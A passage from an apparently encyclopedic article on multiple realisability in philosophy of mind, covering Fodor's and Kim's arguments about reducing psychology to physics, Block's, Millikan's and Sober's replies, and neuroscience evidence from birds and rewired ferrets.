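On the classical model, psychological law (1) follows from the bridge laws (2a) and (2b) and the physical law (3), so it can have exceptions only if at least one of them does. But every psychological generalisation has exceptions, so a reductionist must place them either in the bridge laws or in physics. If they are in the bridge laws, some mental events are not the physical events they were supposed to be, and the reductionist has given up the claim that made reduction attractive. If they are in physics, the unity of science depends on basic laws that sometimes fail. Physics might turn out to have such laws, but it would be odd for reduction to require them.

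The looser model allows psychological laws to have exceptions. Suppose it is a law of psychology that people who want a drink and see a glass of water within reach will take it. Many different physical states can realise wanting the drink, and physical law governs what each of them leads to, so some may not lead to the person taking the glass.

| Realiser of wanting the drink | What it brings about by physical law | Does the person take the glass? |
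|---|---|---|
| P₁ | P₁\*, a realiser of taking the glass | Yes |
| P₂ | P₂\*, a different realiser of taking the glass | Yes |
| P′ | A seizure, which does not realise taking the glass | No |

The person in state P′ is an exception to the psychological law but not to any physical law, since P′ had the effects physics would lead one to expect. A neurologist can explain the case, though a psychologist can say little about it. Fodor took this to be one sense in which physics is basic. A lower science can explain why a psychological law fails, but no lower science could explain the failure of a physical law.

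Psychologists could remove the exceptions by splitting each kind until it had only one sort of realiser, but Fodor thought they would lose far more than they gained. If economists treated each material that people pay with as a separate kind of money, they would avoid exceptions only by giving up their generalisations about money.

Todorović and Bregant explain the exceptions differently. They treat Gresham's law as an idealised model, like the physicist's frictionless plane, that fits the world only under certain background conditions. On their view, the groupings that special scientists use need not be natural kinds, since a scientist can usefully talk about ideal gases without believing that any exist. This is a good criticism of anyone who infers that a grouping is part of nature's own structure because it appears in a science's laws. It is less effective against Fodor, who defines a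 natural kind as a grouping that figures in a science's laws. Their claim that Fodor never explained why special-science laws have exceptions is weaker, because his account of stray realisers such as P′ is an explanation.

### Why there are sciences other than physics

The second advantage concerned the existence of the special sciences. Fodor remarked that if reductionism were true, "the more the special sciences succeed, the more they ought to disappear". Yet they keep multiplying, and the people who work in them rarely check their theories against physics.

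A reductionist can attribute the existence of special sciences to human limitations. Particles are too small to follow and brains are hidden inside skulls, so scientists use palaeontology and psychology instead. Fodor replied that even if brains were visible, neurologists would not know what to look for without psychology. A more serious problem for the reductionist is that very different neural structures may serve the same psychological function, at different times or in different organisms. If so, neurology lacks the kinds that psychological laws are about, however good its instruments become. Fodor concluded that special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together", not because of limits on what people can find out.

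Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, thinks Fodor wavers between a claim about knowledge and a claim about the world. The first is that scientists could never discover or use the laws of psychology by working in the vocabulary of physics, which is easy to believe. The second is that the laws of psychology are something over and above the laws of physics, which is harder to reconcile with Fodor's own view that every event is physical and falls under physical laws. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, suggests that the dispute has suffered because philosophers treat a science's autonomy as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees.

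Fodor's looser model gives neuroscientists plenty to do. They have to discover the mechanisms through which each realiser of a mental state produces its effects, and explain the cases in which the laws of psychology break down. Fodor denied that the kinds of psychology would then turn out to be kinds of neuroscience. Critics sometimes misread him as telling psychologists that they can ignore the brain, a reading his remark about irrelevance invites. Todorović and Bregant argue that if physical descriptions contributed nothing to psychology, cognitive science, which combines psychology with neuroscience and other fields, could not have succeeded as it has.

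## Does multiple realisability show instead that psychology has no single subject?

Fodor thought multiple realisability gave psychologists a subject that no lower science can take over. Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realisability but reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he argued that if pain has many unlike realisers, there may be no science of pain in general, only a science of human pain, another of reptile pain, and so on.

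Kim began with the circularity that Fodor had admitted in his account of kinds and laws. On that account, the disjunction of pain's realisers is not a kind because it appears in no law, and statements about it are not laws because it is not a kind. Calling the disjunction "wildly disjunctive" only labels the problem. Kim wanted an independent reason why such groupings are unfit for laws.

### Jade

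The reason he proposed is that they are not *projectible*. A generalisation is projectible if finding that some cases fit it gives you reason to expect that the next case will. Suppose all the coins in someone's pocket are copper. You can verify this by emptying the pocket, but finding that the first nine are copper gives you little reason to expect that the tenth will be. By contrast, if nine samples of copper conduct electricity, you do have reason to expect that a tenth will. Philosophers often treat projectibility as a mark of a law.

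The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with dissimilar molecular structures. People who did not know this might have thought "jade is green" a well-confirmed law, since millions of samples had been green and none had been any other colour. Kim imagines that someone checks the records and finds that every sample was jadeite. Each sample is still green jade, so it still fits the generalisation. But we should no longer think "jade is green" is well confirmed, because it combines two laws, "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green", and the samples support only the first.

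Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, uses a medical example to show what would go wrong if such groupings were projectible. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis and that there are no contrary cases.

1. Everyone in the records has arthritis, so everyone in them has arthritis or lupus.
2. If "has arthritis or lupus" were projectible, the records would strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus.
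3. That claim implies that ibuprofen helps people who have lupus.
4. Evidence that strongly confirms a claim gives some support to whatever the claim implies.

So the records would support a treatment for lupus without including any lupus patients. Since that is absurd, the grouping is not projectible.

One might object that any kind can be split in this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, and this doesn't undermine the generalisation "emeralds are green". Kim replies that the problem with jade is that jadeite and nephrite do not resemble each other in the ways that matter for predicting their properties, whereas African and non-African emeralds do. The word "or" is not itself the problem. Mineralogists care about microstructure because it determines and explains many of a mineral's other properties.

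### The dilemma

Suppose for simplicity that pain has three realisers, Nₕ in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles and Nₘ in Martians. It is then a law of nature that a creature is in pain if and only if it is in Nₕ, Nᵣ or Nₘ. Fodor now has two options.

- He can accept that the disjunction is a kind. Then the statement linking it to pain links a kind to a kind, and his objection to reducing psychology lapses.
- He can deny that the disjunction is a kind. But pain and the disjunction go together in every case the laws of nature allow, so it is hard to see how pain could be a kind either. Jade is no better a mineral kind than "jadeite or nephrite".

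Kim thought the second option more plausible. He supposed that psychologists had confirmed in humans a law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Functionalists think such a law holds because of the way human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so evidence about humans gives no reason to expect the law to hold for Martians.

A critic could reject the dilemma from the start by arguing that nothing can be lawfully equivalent to such a mixed list, because mixed lists do not figure in laws. Block replies that a statement can follow from the laws of nature without looking like a law. If all metals expand when heated, then every metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese. Perhaps nobody would call that a law, but it cannot be false while the laws of nature hold. Kim needs pain to be equivalent to the list only in this weaker sense. The critic could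 add that the list may be infinite, but it is not clear why an infinite list would defeat a reduction.

Role functionalists can reply more naturally that pain is a single higher-level property, however varied its realisers are. Kim thinks this only redescribes the disjunction. If Nₕ, Nᵣ and Nₘ are all the states that play the role, then having one of the states that play it is just having Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ. But these may not be the same property. "One of the guests is late" and "Ann or Bob is late" come to the same thing if Ann and Bob are the only guests, but there could have been other guests. Similarly, as Loewer notes in setting out Fodor's view, something might play a functional role in a world whose physics is quite unlike ours. If so, pain is not strictly the same property as the disjunction of the realisers that our laws permit. Kim's argument from jade doesn't require them to be the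 same, though, because psychologists only make predictions about creatures that our laws permit.

### Causal powers

Kim also gives an argument that does not depend on confirmation. Its first premise is that scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers. Its second, the *causal inheritance principle*, is that if a physical state realises someone's pain on some occasion, that instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of that physical state. So your pain has the powers of Nₕ and the Martian's has the powers of Nₘ. By hypothesis, Nₕ and Nₘ are different causal kinds, so your pain and the Martian's belong to different scientific kinds.

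Anyone who rejects causal inheritance has to say that a pain can do something its realiser cannot. Kim thought no serious physicalist could accept that, since it would mean that physical effects sometimes lack a full physical explanation. (The same worry drives his better-known argument that physical causes leave mental ones with nothing to do.)

The premise about kinds is the weaker one, because it requires members of a kind to have *similar* causal powers. Anything that realises pain has to cause roughly what pain causes, such as a desire for relief, or it would not be playing the pain role. Human and Martian pains must therefore have some powers in common. Whether they have enough in common to be one kind is a matter of degree, but the argument treats it as a yes-or-no question.

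### One reduction for each species

Lewis had already proposed identifying pain with a different physical state in each species in a 1969 review of the volume that contained Putnam's paper. *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) developed the idea with two imaginary cases. Lewis's Martian has a hydraulic mind. Pinching its skin inflates small cavities in its feet, which distresses it and makes it try to stop you. The inflation plays the pain role in Martians, so the Martian is in pain. Lewis's madman has the same brain state as other people in pain, but in him moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it turns his thoughts to mathematics. Lewis wanted to say that the madman is in pain too, so he held that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the pain role in its *population*, normally its species, even if the state plays a different role in that individual.

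Kim turned this kind of restricted identity into an account of how psychology reduces. Each bridge law applies to one species or one type of physical structure:

- if x is human, then x is in pain ⇄ x is in Nₕ
- if x is a Martian, then x is in pain ⇄ x is in Nₘ

With enough laws of the first sort, scientists could derive human psychology from human neurophysiology, much as Nagel described, and Martian psychology separately from Martian physiology. Kim calls these *local reductions*. If the two species obey the same psychological laws, those laws will have two different physical explanations, since, as Kim writes, "if psychological properties are multiply realized, so is psychology itself".

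Differences between people, and within one person after an injury, are as much a problem for Kim as for Lewis. Kim replies that neuroscientists would not look for the neural basis of a human capacity unless they had good reason to think that people are broadly alike. If they were wrong, psychology could be reduced for a narrower group, and each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. Block extends this idea to "Ned-pain" and even "Ned-pain-now". So narrow a reduction may still be true, but it is useless, because a bridge law for one person at one moment predicts nothing about anyone else. Kim accepts that research would then not be worthwhile, and he calls it a fortunate fact that humans are similar enough for there to be a human psychology.

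### What would human and octopus pain still have in common?

Block had asked Lewis what makes all these different states pains, and Kim faces the same question. Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith objected that on the species-by-species view, pains in different species have nothing in common, which they thought amounted to denying that there is such a thing as pain. Kim answers, as Lewis did, that the states share the pain role, and adds that functionalists have no other answer. Functionalists who believe in multiple realisability never expected all pains to share anything intrinsic.

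That leaves open whether there is a general property of pain in addition to human pain, octopus pain and the rest. Kim says we can either keep the general property and accept that it is a disjunction of physical states, or say that there is a *concept* of pain, with shared criteria for applying it, but no single property in nature that it picks out. People can recognise jade by its colour and hardness, for example, although mineralogists have no theory of jade. Kim distinguishes this second option from the view that beliefs and pains, like witches and phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things), do not exist. On his view, people and octopuses really are in pain, and human pain may be a scientific kind.

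If Kim were right, we could still say that an octopus feels pain. But evidence about human pain would no longer count as evidence about octopus pain, and any law about pain in general would be a bundle of separate laws with the same wording. Role functionalists could still say that a person and an octopus share a mental state, but they would mean only that both creatures fit one description. Those who think that all pains share a feeling would object more strongly, but as Kim says, they would reject the reduction of pain even if every species had the same brain state. Kim concludes that psychology remains "scientific, though perhaps not a science".

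### Is pain like jade?

Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997) that jade has a closed list of realisers and pain has an open one. Only jadeite and nephrite can be jade, and glass treated to look and behave like jade would still be glass. By contrast, there could be silicon creatures that feel pain, even if there have never been any. The difference is real, but Block thinks it helps Kim. If evidence about one of jade's two realisers does not carry over to the other, there is even less reason to expect evidence about one realiser of pain to carry over to all the others on an endless list.

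The contrast does suggest another difference. A state gets onto pain's list by having certain effects, so the items on the list must be alike in having those effects. Block uses sleeping drugs to show that this similarity may give little reason to expect others. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different, but both put people to sleep. Suppose you test many sleeping drugs and find that they all cause cancer, then learn that every sample was secobarbital. You would have little reason to expect diazepam to cause cancer, even though it also puts people to sleep.

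Fodor also held that confirmation depends on how we describe things, so evidence for a law about pain need not be evidence for the corresponding statement about Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ, even though pain and the disjunction apply to the same creatures. That is true for a psychologist who does not know this. But Block points out that Kim can appeal to objective support, the support evidence gives a claim whether or not anyone realises it. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, adds that once people know the equivalence, any probabilistic theory of confirmation that takes account of it will treat the two statements alike. So Fodor's point explains how psychologists can make progress without knowing the physics, but it gives them no reason to generalise from humans to Martians.

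Fodor also compares two hypotheses. One is that any of the listed physical states leads to anxiety. The other is that these states all realise pain, and that pain leads to anxiety. The second is logically stronger, and Fodor held that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer the strongest claim that fits the evidence. Sober replies that the two hypotheses are not rivals, and that one can strengthen any hypothesis by adding an irrelevant claim. A reductionist can also accept the stronger hypothesis and still explain the law about pain in terms of the physical states that realise pain.

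Fodor can still appeal to the fact that very different physical processes produce reliable large-scale regularities. Loewer quotes Fodor's admission that he did not "even know how to think about why". Kim was pressing him on this point, asking why Martian brains should obey the same laws as ours if they work quite differently.

### Why unlike realisers might behave alike

Block offers a partial answer. He argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making a thing that fits a given description, which he calls the Disney Principle. Teacups talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that can think needs more structure than a teacup, and probably can't be made entirely of gas. Within these limits, natural selection, learning and deliberate design push creatures towards similar solutions. Eyes that evolved separately resemble each other partly because any eye must carry light to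 a sensitive surface without scrambling it, and partly because few materials are transparent enough to do that.

Block's best example is a law of Roger Shepard's. If you enjoy an unfamiliar fruit, you will probably try others like it. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new item like the old one falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract space of perceived similarity. The curve fits pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build the same curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. So there is reason to expect it in other evolved creatures, whatever their brains are made of.

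Other regularities depend on how a particular brain or body happens to be put together, so there is no reason to expect them in a Martian. In the Second World War, American pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt pain in teeth on which dentists had once worked without local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the areas of the brain that serve the hand and the cheek are next to each other.

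Block concludes that Kim is right about regularities like the second group and wrong about those like Shepard's. Pain or perception may be a good kind for predicting some properties and a poor one for others, with degrees in between. Even with jade, a million green samples of jadeite give some reason to expect nephrite to be green, since there are only so many ways of making a stone that looks like jade. Kim assumes in both options of his dilemma that a grouping either is a kind or is not, and Block thinks neither Kim nor Fodor was entitled to assume this.

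Block himself says it is uncertain how much of psychology this saves. We can't assume that evolution would make pain distracting in every creature. Distraction makes a creature attend to its injury, but someone with a sprained ankle who is being chased by a bear would do better not to think about the ankle. Evolutionary stories like this are easy to make up, and it is hard to know which features selection favoured and which are by-products. The Disney Principle covers by-products too, but nobody knows how tight its limits are. Shepard stressed that his law can be found largely by thinking about the problem, so it's a poor guide to what most experiments in psychology will find. Block also doubts that there is a science of all possible perception.

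His reply also leaves the argument from causal powers mostly unanswered. Pens resemble each other because people design them to write, so you can predict that the next pen will not dissolve in its own ink. It doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything. Block suggests that projectible kinds, which support such predictions, may differ from causally effective kinds.

### Shared history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that selection does much less to unify a science than this suggests. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* describes how fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions, using different bones and muscles. Selection explains why they all swim that way, but it gives us no reason to expect them to be alike in anything else. Nor do all animals that swim underwater do so like fish, since frogs do not. Block can reply that physical constraints bring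 further similarities, but he would have to show this case by case.

Millikan argues that scientists can generalise about a group only if there is a reason why its members are alike. One possible reason is a shared inner nature. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has measured it for every pure sample. Another is a shared history, in which the members are copies of one another or of the same model, or took shape in the same surroundings. Cats are alike because they come from cats, and since copying is imperfect, a Manx cat can lack a tail and still be a cat. Millikan's other example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. These cars were built from one set of plans on similar machines, so their owners could expect the wings to rust long before the engine wore out. Jade has neither kind of unity, because jadeite and nephrite have many of the same properties for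 different reasons.

Humans are a historical kind, so there can be a science of human psychology, with rough laws that have exceptions. Martians share no history with us. Millikan therefore agrees with Kim that human, Martian and robot psychology would be different sciences (unless the robots' designers had copied us), and calls a single science of rational beings as such "quite out of the question". She counts ape psychology as a separate science too, which is harder to reconcile with her own test, because humans and apes have common ancestors and that should justify some inferences from one to the other. By the same test, we should be more cautious about inferences between humans and octopuses, whose line separated from ours far earlier.

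Millikan differs from Kim about what divides the sciences. Kim thinks a mental kind splits wherever its realisers differ in kind, while Millikan thinks one historical kind can contain many mechanisms. People start life with similar needs and learn to meet them in different ways. Some get what they want by charm and others by threats or tears, and people who want to reach New York may take the train, the bus or one of several roads. The same desire can thus lead reliably to the same result by different mechanisms, and "people who want company tend to find some" may be a true generalisation about humans. It would be odd to break up human psychology because those mechanisms differ.

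Millikan also raises a problem for functional definitions. If one long Ramsey sentence defines all the mental states together, any creature that has those states obeys every law in the sentence by definition, so studying humans could not give us evidence that Martians obey them too. Kim's anxiety law therefore works as an example only if it is not part of the definition of pain. If it is, a Martian whose injuries never make it anxious is not in pain. Psychofunctionalists put more laws into their definitions, so they leave fewer to discover across species.

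Richard Boyd's *homeostatic property clusters* are related to Millikan's historical kinds. Each cluster is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some process, such as interbreeding in many species, keeps them together. Molina Marchese (2024) uses the idea to argue that some disjunctive properties are natural kinds. If the disjunction of pain's realisers is one of them, pain can be a kind after all. But this is the first option in Kim's dilemma, and a defender of Fodor who takes it gives up the original objection to reduction.

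### Can physics explain a law with many realisers?

Sober thinks the objection was weak anyway, and defends the derivation that Fodor rejected. The derivation joins the separate physical laws with "or", adds lists of the realisers of pain and of anxiety, and concludes that pain causes anxiety. Fodor complained that statements containing such lists are not laws. Sober asks why that should stop the derivation from explaining the law about pain. The laws of nature guarantee that the premises are true, so they also guarantee the conclusion. It is also not obvious that laws cannot be disjunctive. At a certain pressure water boils at any temperature above 100°C, that is, at 101°C or at 102°C and so on. Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures. Sober agrees, but does not see how this shows that a law can never cover different processes.

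The derivation explains why each creature in pain becomes anxious, but not why every realiser of pain leads to a realiser of anxiety. Loewer discusses an example that Philip Kitcher uses to make this complaint. In the early eighteenth century John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. Tracing the physical causes of every birth could in principle account for each year's total, but it would still leave the run of years with more boys looking like a coincidence. The statistician R. A. Fisher's explanation, based on natural selection, removes that impression.

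Sober sees no need to choose between the two sorts of explanation. One is more general and the other is more detailed, and which is better depends on what someone wants to know. His example from medicine shows why detail can matter. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The risk of lung cancer among smokers is then an average of the risks from each, weighted by how many smokers inhale it:

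Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

To take invented figures, if A₁ carries a risk of 20 per cent and A₂ a risk of 10 per cent, and half of smokers inhale each, the overall risk is 15 per cent. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that nine smokers in ten inhale A₁, the overall risk rises to 19 per cent, although neither chemical has become more dangerous. Sober notes that if laws must hold unchanged over time, it is doubtful that a figure like this counts as a law. This helps Kim, because if pains in different species cause anxiety at different rates, the rate for pain in general depends on how many creatures of each species there are.

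Even so, Sober provides one of the best reasons for resisting Kim's conclusion about science. Biologists' models of how altruism evolves use the concept of fitness, roughly an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. The physical basis of fitness in a beetle has little in common with its basis in an oak, yet the models are well confirmed, and their generality makes them useful. If having many unlike realisers were enough to break up a science, evolutionary biology should have broken up. Hartry Field suggested a similar counterexample from mechanics, which has general laws about rigid bodies although different forces keep glass and ice rigid. Block thinks Kim can answer Field's example, since the laws concern an idealised, purely geometrical rigidity. One could similarly reply that the general part of the theory of fitness is mathematics and that the empirical findings concern particular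 species. This reply has some force, but it would reclassify much of evolutionary biology as mathematics.

### What sort of independence is left?

Fodor's stronger claim was that psychology's laws are over and above the laws of physics. According to Loewer, Fodor used to explain this with a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws. The angels ask what physics to use, and God tells them that any physics will do, as long as it makes those laws true.

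Loewer objects that if everything consists of physical things and the laws of physics are complete, the extra laws make no difference. Imagine two worlds with the same physical facts and the same physical laws, but only one has a basic law that pain causes anxiety. The physical facts fix who is in pain, so the same individuals feel pain in both worlds, and anxiety follows just as often. What would have happened if someone had been in pain is also the same in both, at least where the laws of physics allow that person to have been in pain. Scientists in both worlds would make the same predictions with the same success. And if Arbuthnot's male years already follow from physics, an extra law could not stop them from looking like a coincidence.

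The one remaining difference is that psychological laws, if basic, might still have held under another physics, as in the story about the angels, but no experiment could test this. Loewer therefore keeps only the weaker claim about knowledge, that psychologists can establish laws without knowing how physical processes produce them. The laws still hold because of the physics, and he expects physics to explain why such patterns exist, as statistical mechanics has begun to do for heat.

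Todorović and Bregant, who deny that the special sciences need natural kinds, borrow the invented word "grugru" from the philosopher Michael Devitt. It applies to anything that is an acid, a river or a bachelor. The grouping is arbitrary, but acids, rivers and bachelors all exist. They argue that the groupings of a special science can likewise be somewhat arbitrary without being unreal. This is close to what Kim says about jade, and it has the same difficulty. Nobody can learn about rivers by studying bachelors, so they need to explain why psychologists' groupings support predictions when grugru does not. They appeal again to the background conditions of a science's models, and think that multiple realisability often disappears once scientists spell those conditions out. For Gresham's law, the conditions include coins that people can melt down. For a law about pain, they would presumably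 include the creature's species, and stating that condition would turn the law into one of Kim's local laws.

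## Is the same mental state really found in different kinds of brain?

Fodor and Kim both accepted multiple realisability, but neither had much evidence about real brains. Since the late 1990s several philosophers have challenged the claim, doubting that neuroscientists have found one kind of mental state with different kinds of realiser. Some also doubt that anything could share our mental states without having a brain much like ours.

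### Actual and possible cases

Figdor (2010) explains in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* that *multiple realisation* usually means that different realisers actually exist, while *multiple realisability* also covers cases that are merely possible. Arguments against reducing the mind to the brain differ in which of the two they rely on.

| Conclusion | What would support it |
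|---|---|
| Pain and C-fibre firing are not the same property | A possible creature in pain without C-fibre firing, even one that the laws of nature rule out |
| No law ties pain to a single kind of brain state (Putnam) | A creature that the laws of nature allow, whether or not it exists |
| Psychology does not reduce to brain science (Fodor) | Realisers that the laws of nature allow and that form no single physical kind |
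| Psychology does not reduce even one species at a time (against Lewis and Kim) | Different realisers within one species, or within one animal |

No brain scan could settle whether the creature in the top row is possible. Polger and Shapiro set aside arguments that rely on such creatures in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), writing that "stories about Commander Data are not data" (quoted in Levin's 2016 review; Data is the android in *Star Trek*). Laboratory evidence bears on the other three conclusions. If an octopus had the same hunger as us but a different physical state realised it, that would support Putnam and probably Fodor. It would not count against Lewis or Kim, who expected species to differ.

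### How neuroscientists divide up brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that neuroscientists compare activity in brain areas, not the physical-chemical states Putnam wrote of. These comparisons depend heavily on how neuroscientists decide that two animals have the same area. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into 47 areas by the types of cell and the thickness of the cell layers in each. He examined 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas that seemed to correspond. His criteria were anatomical, but he chose them in the hope of explaining what each area does.

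Later researchers relied on function more openly. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey. Brodmann's criterion picked out only a minority of them. About half could be identified by their orderly maps of the visual field, and nearly all by their connections with other areas. Maps and connections both matter to what an area does. Researchers also did this work on monkeys largely to understand human sight.

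Bechtel and Mundale conclude that if neuroscientists use psychological function to decide which areas are the same, and then find the same areas across species, there is little room left for one function with many realisers. They add that facts about the brain have changed psychologists' ideas about the mind. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to separate a pathway that analyses what an object is from one that analyses where it is. Nobody would have been likely to divide seeing in that way from behaviour alone. (Later work showed that the two pathways exchange a good deal of information.)

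The argument seems to assume that if a mental state had many realisers, brain scientists could tell psychologists nothing about it. Aizawa and Gillett reject that assumption in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*. They use the example of a channel in a nerve cell that lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks other ions. The channel consists of protein molecules that form a gate by shifting when the nearby electric charge changes. Anyone who knows what the channel does can reject a theory of the proteins that would make this impossible, and anyone who knows the proteins can reject some theories of the channel. Neither inference requires that only one arrangement of proteins would work. So we should expect the cooperation that Bechtel and Mundale describe even if multiple realisation is common.

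The species in these studies are also related. Humans and macaques inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we should expect the areas to match. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that only traits which evolved separately can test the claim. Similarly, comparing sparrows with robins would tell us little about whether there is more than one way to make a wing.

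### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale also suggest why the claim seemed obvious. Philosophers described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Humans and octopuses both count as hungry because both look for food, even though they look for different food in different ways. Their brains count as different because the details differ. Mind and brain match if we describe both at the same level of detail. With coarse descriptions we may find one sort of hunger and one sort of brain activity, and with fine descriptions we find two of each.

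Kim had made a related point in 1972, as the philosopher Ronald Endicott recounts. Two samples of gas at the same temperature differ in the position and direction of every molecule but share a physical property, their mean kinetic energy. Differences among realisers refute the identity theory only if there is no underlying property that all the realisers share and nothing else has.

The diagnosis is a fair criticism of anyone who moves straight from "octopus brains look different" to "octopuses realise hunger differently". But Bechtel and Mundale need the stronger claim that a coarser description of the brain will always reveal a match, and nothing guarantees this. A description broad enough to cover both the human and the octopus might be no more than "whatever activity makes the animal look for food", which describes a functional role rather than a kind of brain state.

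### Corkscrews

Answering this question requires a way to tell which physical differences matter. In a 2000 paper, Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two realisers count as different only if they differ in how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull out a cork in the same way, so they are not different realisers. But a waiter's corkscrew, which has a single hinged lever, and a corkscrew with two levers pull it out in different ways, so they are different realisers.

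Polger and Shapiro turned this into four conditions. A and B are different realisers of the same kind if:

1. one way of classifying things puts A and B in the same kind;
2. another way of classifying them puts A and B in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first;
4. the difference between them goes beyond the ordinary variation among things of one kind.

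Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two with handles of slightly different lengths meet the third condition, because length affects leverage, but fail the fourth. The single-lever and double-lever designs meet all four.

In *Bird Brains*, Polger and Shapiro (2017) apply the conditions to hearing. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, which has layers. Birds have no neocortex and use a forebrain structure whose cells form clusters.

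- *Is it the same mental kind?* Polger and Shapiro grant for the sake of argument that birds and mammals hear in the same sense, though they think this needs evidence, since the animals lead very different lives.
- *Are the brains of different kinds?* They are if we classify them by overall anatomy, as layered or clustered.
- *Does that difference affect how the animals hear?* Polger and Shapiro think not. They rely on the neuroscientist Harvey Karten, who argued from 1969 onwards that the bird's auditory cells have much the same shapes and connections as the mammal's and perform similar or identical computations. On this view the same circuit lies in layers in one animal and in clusters in the other.
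- *Is the difference more than ordinary variation?* Polger and Shapiro treat position here as an individual difference, like the length of a corkscrew's handle.

Polger and Shapiro conclude provisionally that birds and mammals hear by the same kind of neural mechanism. They also cite evidence from 2012 that both inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor.

### Chickens, geckos and mice

A study published in *Science* makes it harder to believe that birds and mammals inherited their sensory circuits from a common ancestor. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared how forebrain circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice, establishing when each neuron formed and which genes were active in individual cells. Neurons at corresponding points in the circuits form at different times and in different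 brain regions in the three species, and the sequences of gene activity in the main excitatory neurons diverge early. Yet the circuits of birds and mammals end up functionally similar. The researchers infer that the two groups evolved them separately.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compares atlases of forebrain cell types from chickens and other species. According to Labroots (2025), some bird cells, including cells in the hippocampus, resemble mammalian ones in their gene activity. The blog post *Mammals and birds took different paths* (2025) lists another study that found similarities between bird and mammalian forebrains by comparing enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on both the circuit study and the cell atlas, said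 that "evolution has found multiple solutions for building complex brains".

García-Moreno was talking about how brains develop, so this does not establish multiple realisation. By Shapiro's test, it makes no difference whether a corkscrew's parts were cast or forged. If the finished circuits process sound in the same way, birds and mammals share a realiser that develops by two routes. Defenders of multiple realisation could reply that the neurons differ in the genes they use and that some of those differences may affect how they process sound, though nobody has shown that they do.

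Separate evolution also makes the comparison between birds and mammals a better test than Polger and Shapiro could earlier claim. Similar circuits inherited from a common ancestor would prove little, but similar circuits that evolved independently suggest that there are few good ways to do the job, at least for animals that start with similar neurons.

### Seeing with auditory cortex

von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, looked for different realisers within one animal. They rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets so that, in one half of the brain, visual signals went to the auditory cortex. The other half developed normally. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test. The researchers trained each ferret to go left when a light reached the normal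 half of its brain, and right when it heard a sound. Then they presented a light to the rewired half. A ferret that took the light for a sound would go right, but the ferrets went left.

The researchers also checked which tissue was responsible. The ferrets could still identify lights after the researchers destroyed the relay that normally carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, but they lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

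A defender of multiple realisation can say that each rewired ferret detects light with visual cortex on one side and auditory cortex on the other. Polger and Shapiro reply, in Levin's account, that rewired ferrets do worse than normal ones on several tests of visual discrimination. How well they see depends on how far the cells of their auditory cortex have rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex. In a companion study, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that the rewired cortex had developed groups of cells that respond to lines at the same angle, as visual cortex does. This suggests that the ferrets have similar tissue in an unusual place.

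*Against cortical reorganisation* argues that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require cells tuned to the angle of a line. Auditory cortex may be able to detect any signal that reaches it, without taking on a new role. This weakens both sides' arguments, because detecting a light is too simple a form of seeing to show either that different tissue can support full vision or that the tissue must first become visual cortex.

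Polger and Shapiro count the rewired auditory cortex and ordinary visual cortex as one kind because their cells are similarly organised. Levin objects that this organisation may be functional rather than physical. Polger and Shapiro also say that it begs the question to assume that a machine with our psychology would have parts that differ relevantly from those of human brains. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard is so loose that the identity theory starts to look like functionalism.

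### One rhythm, many settings

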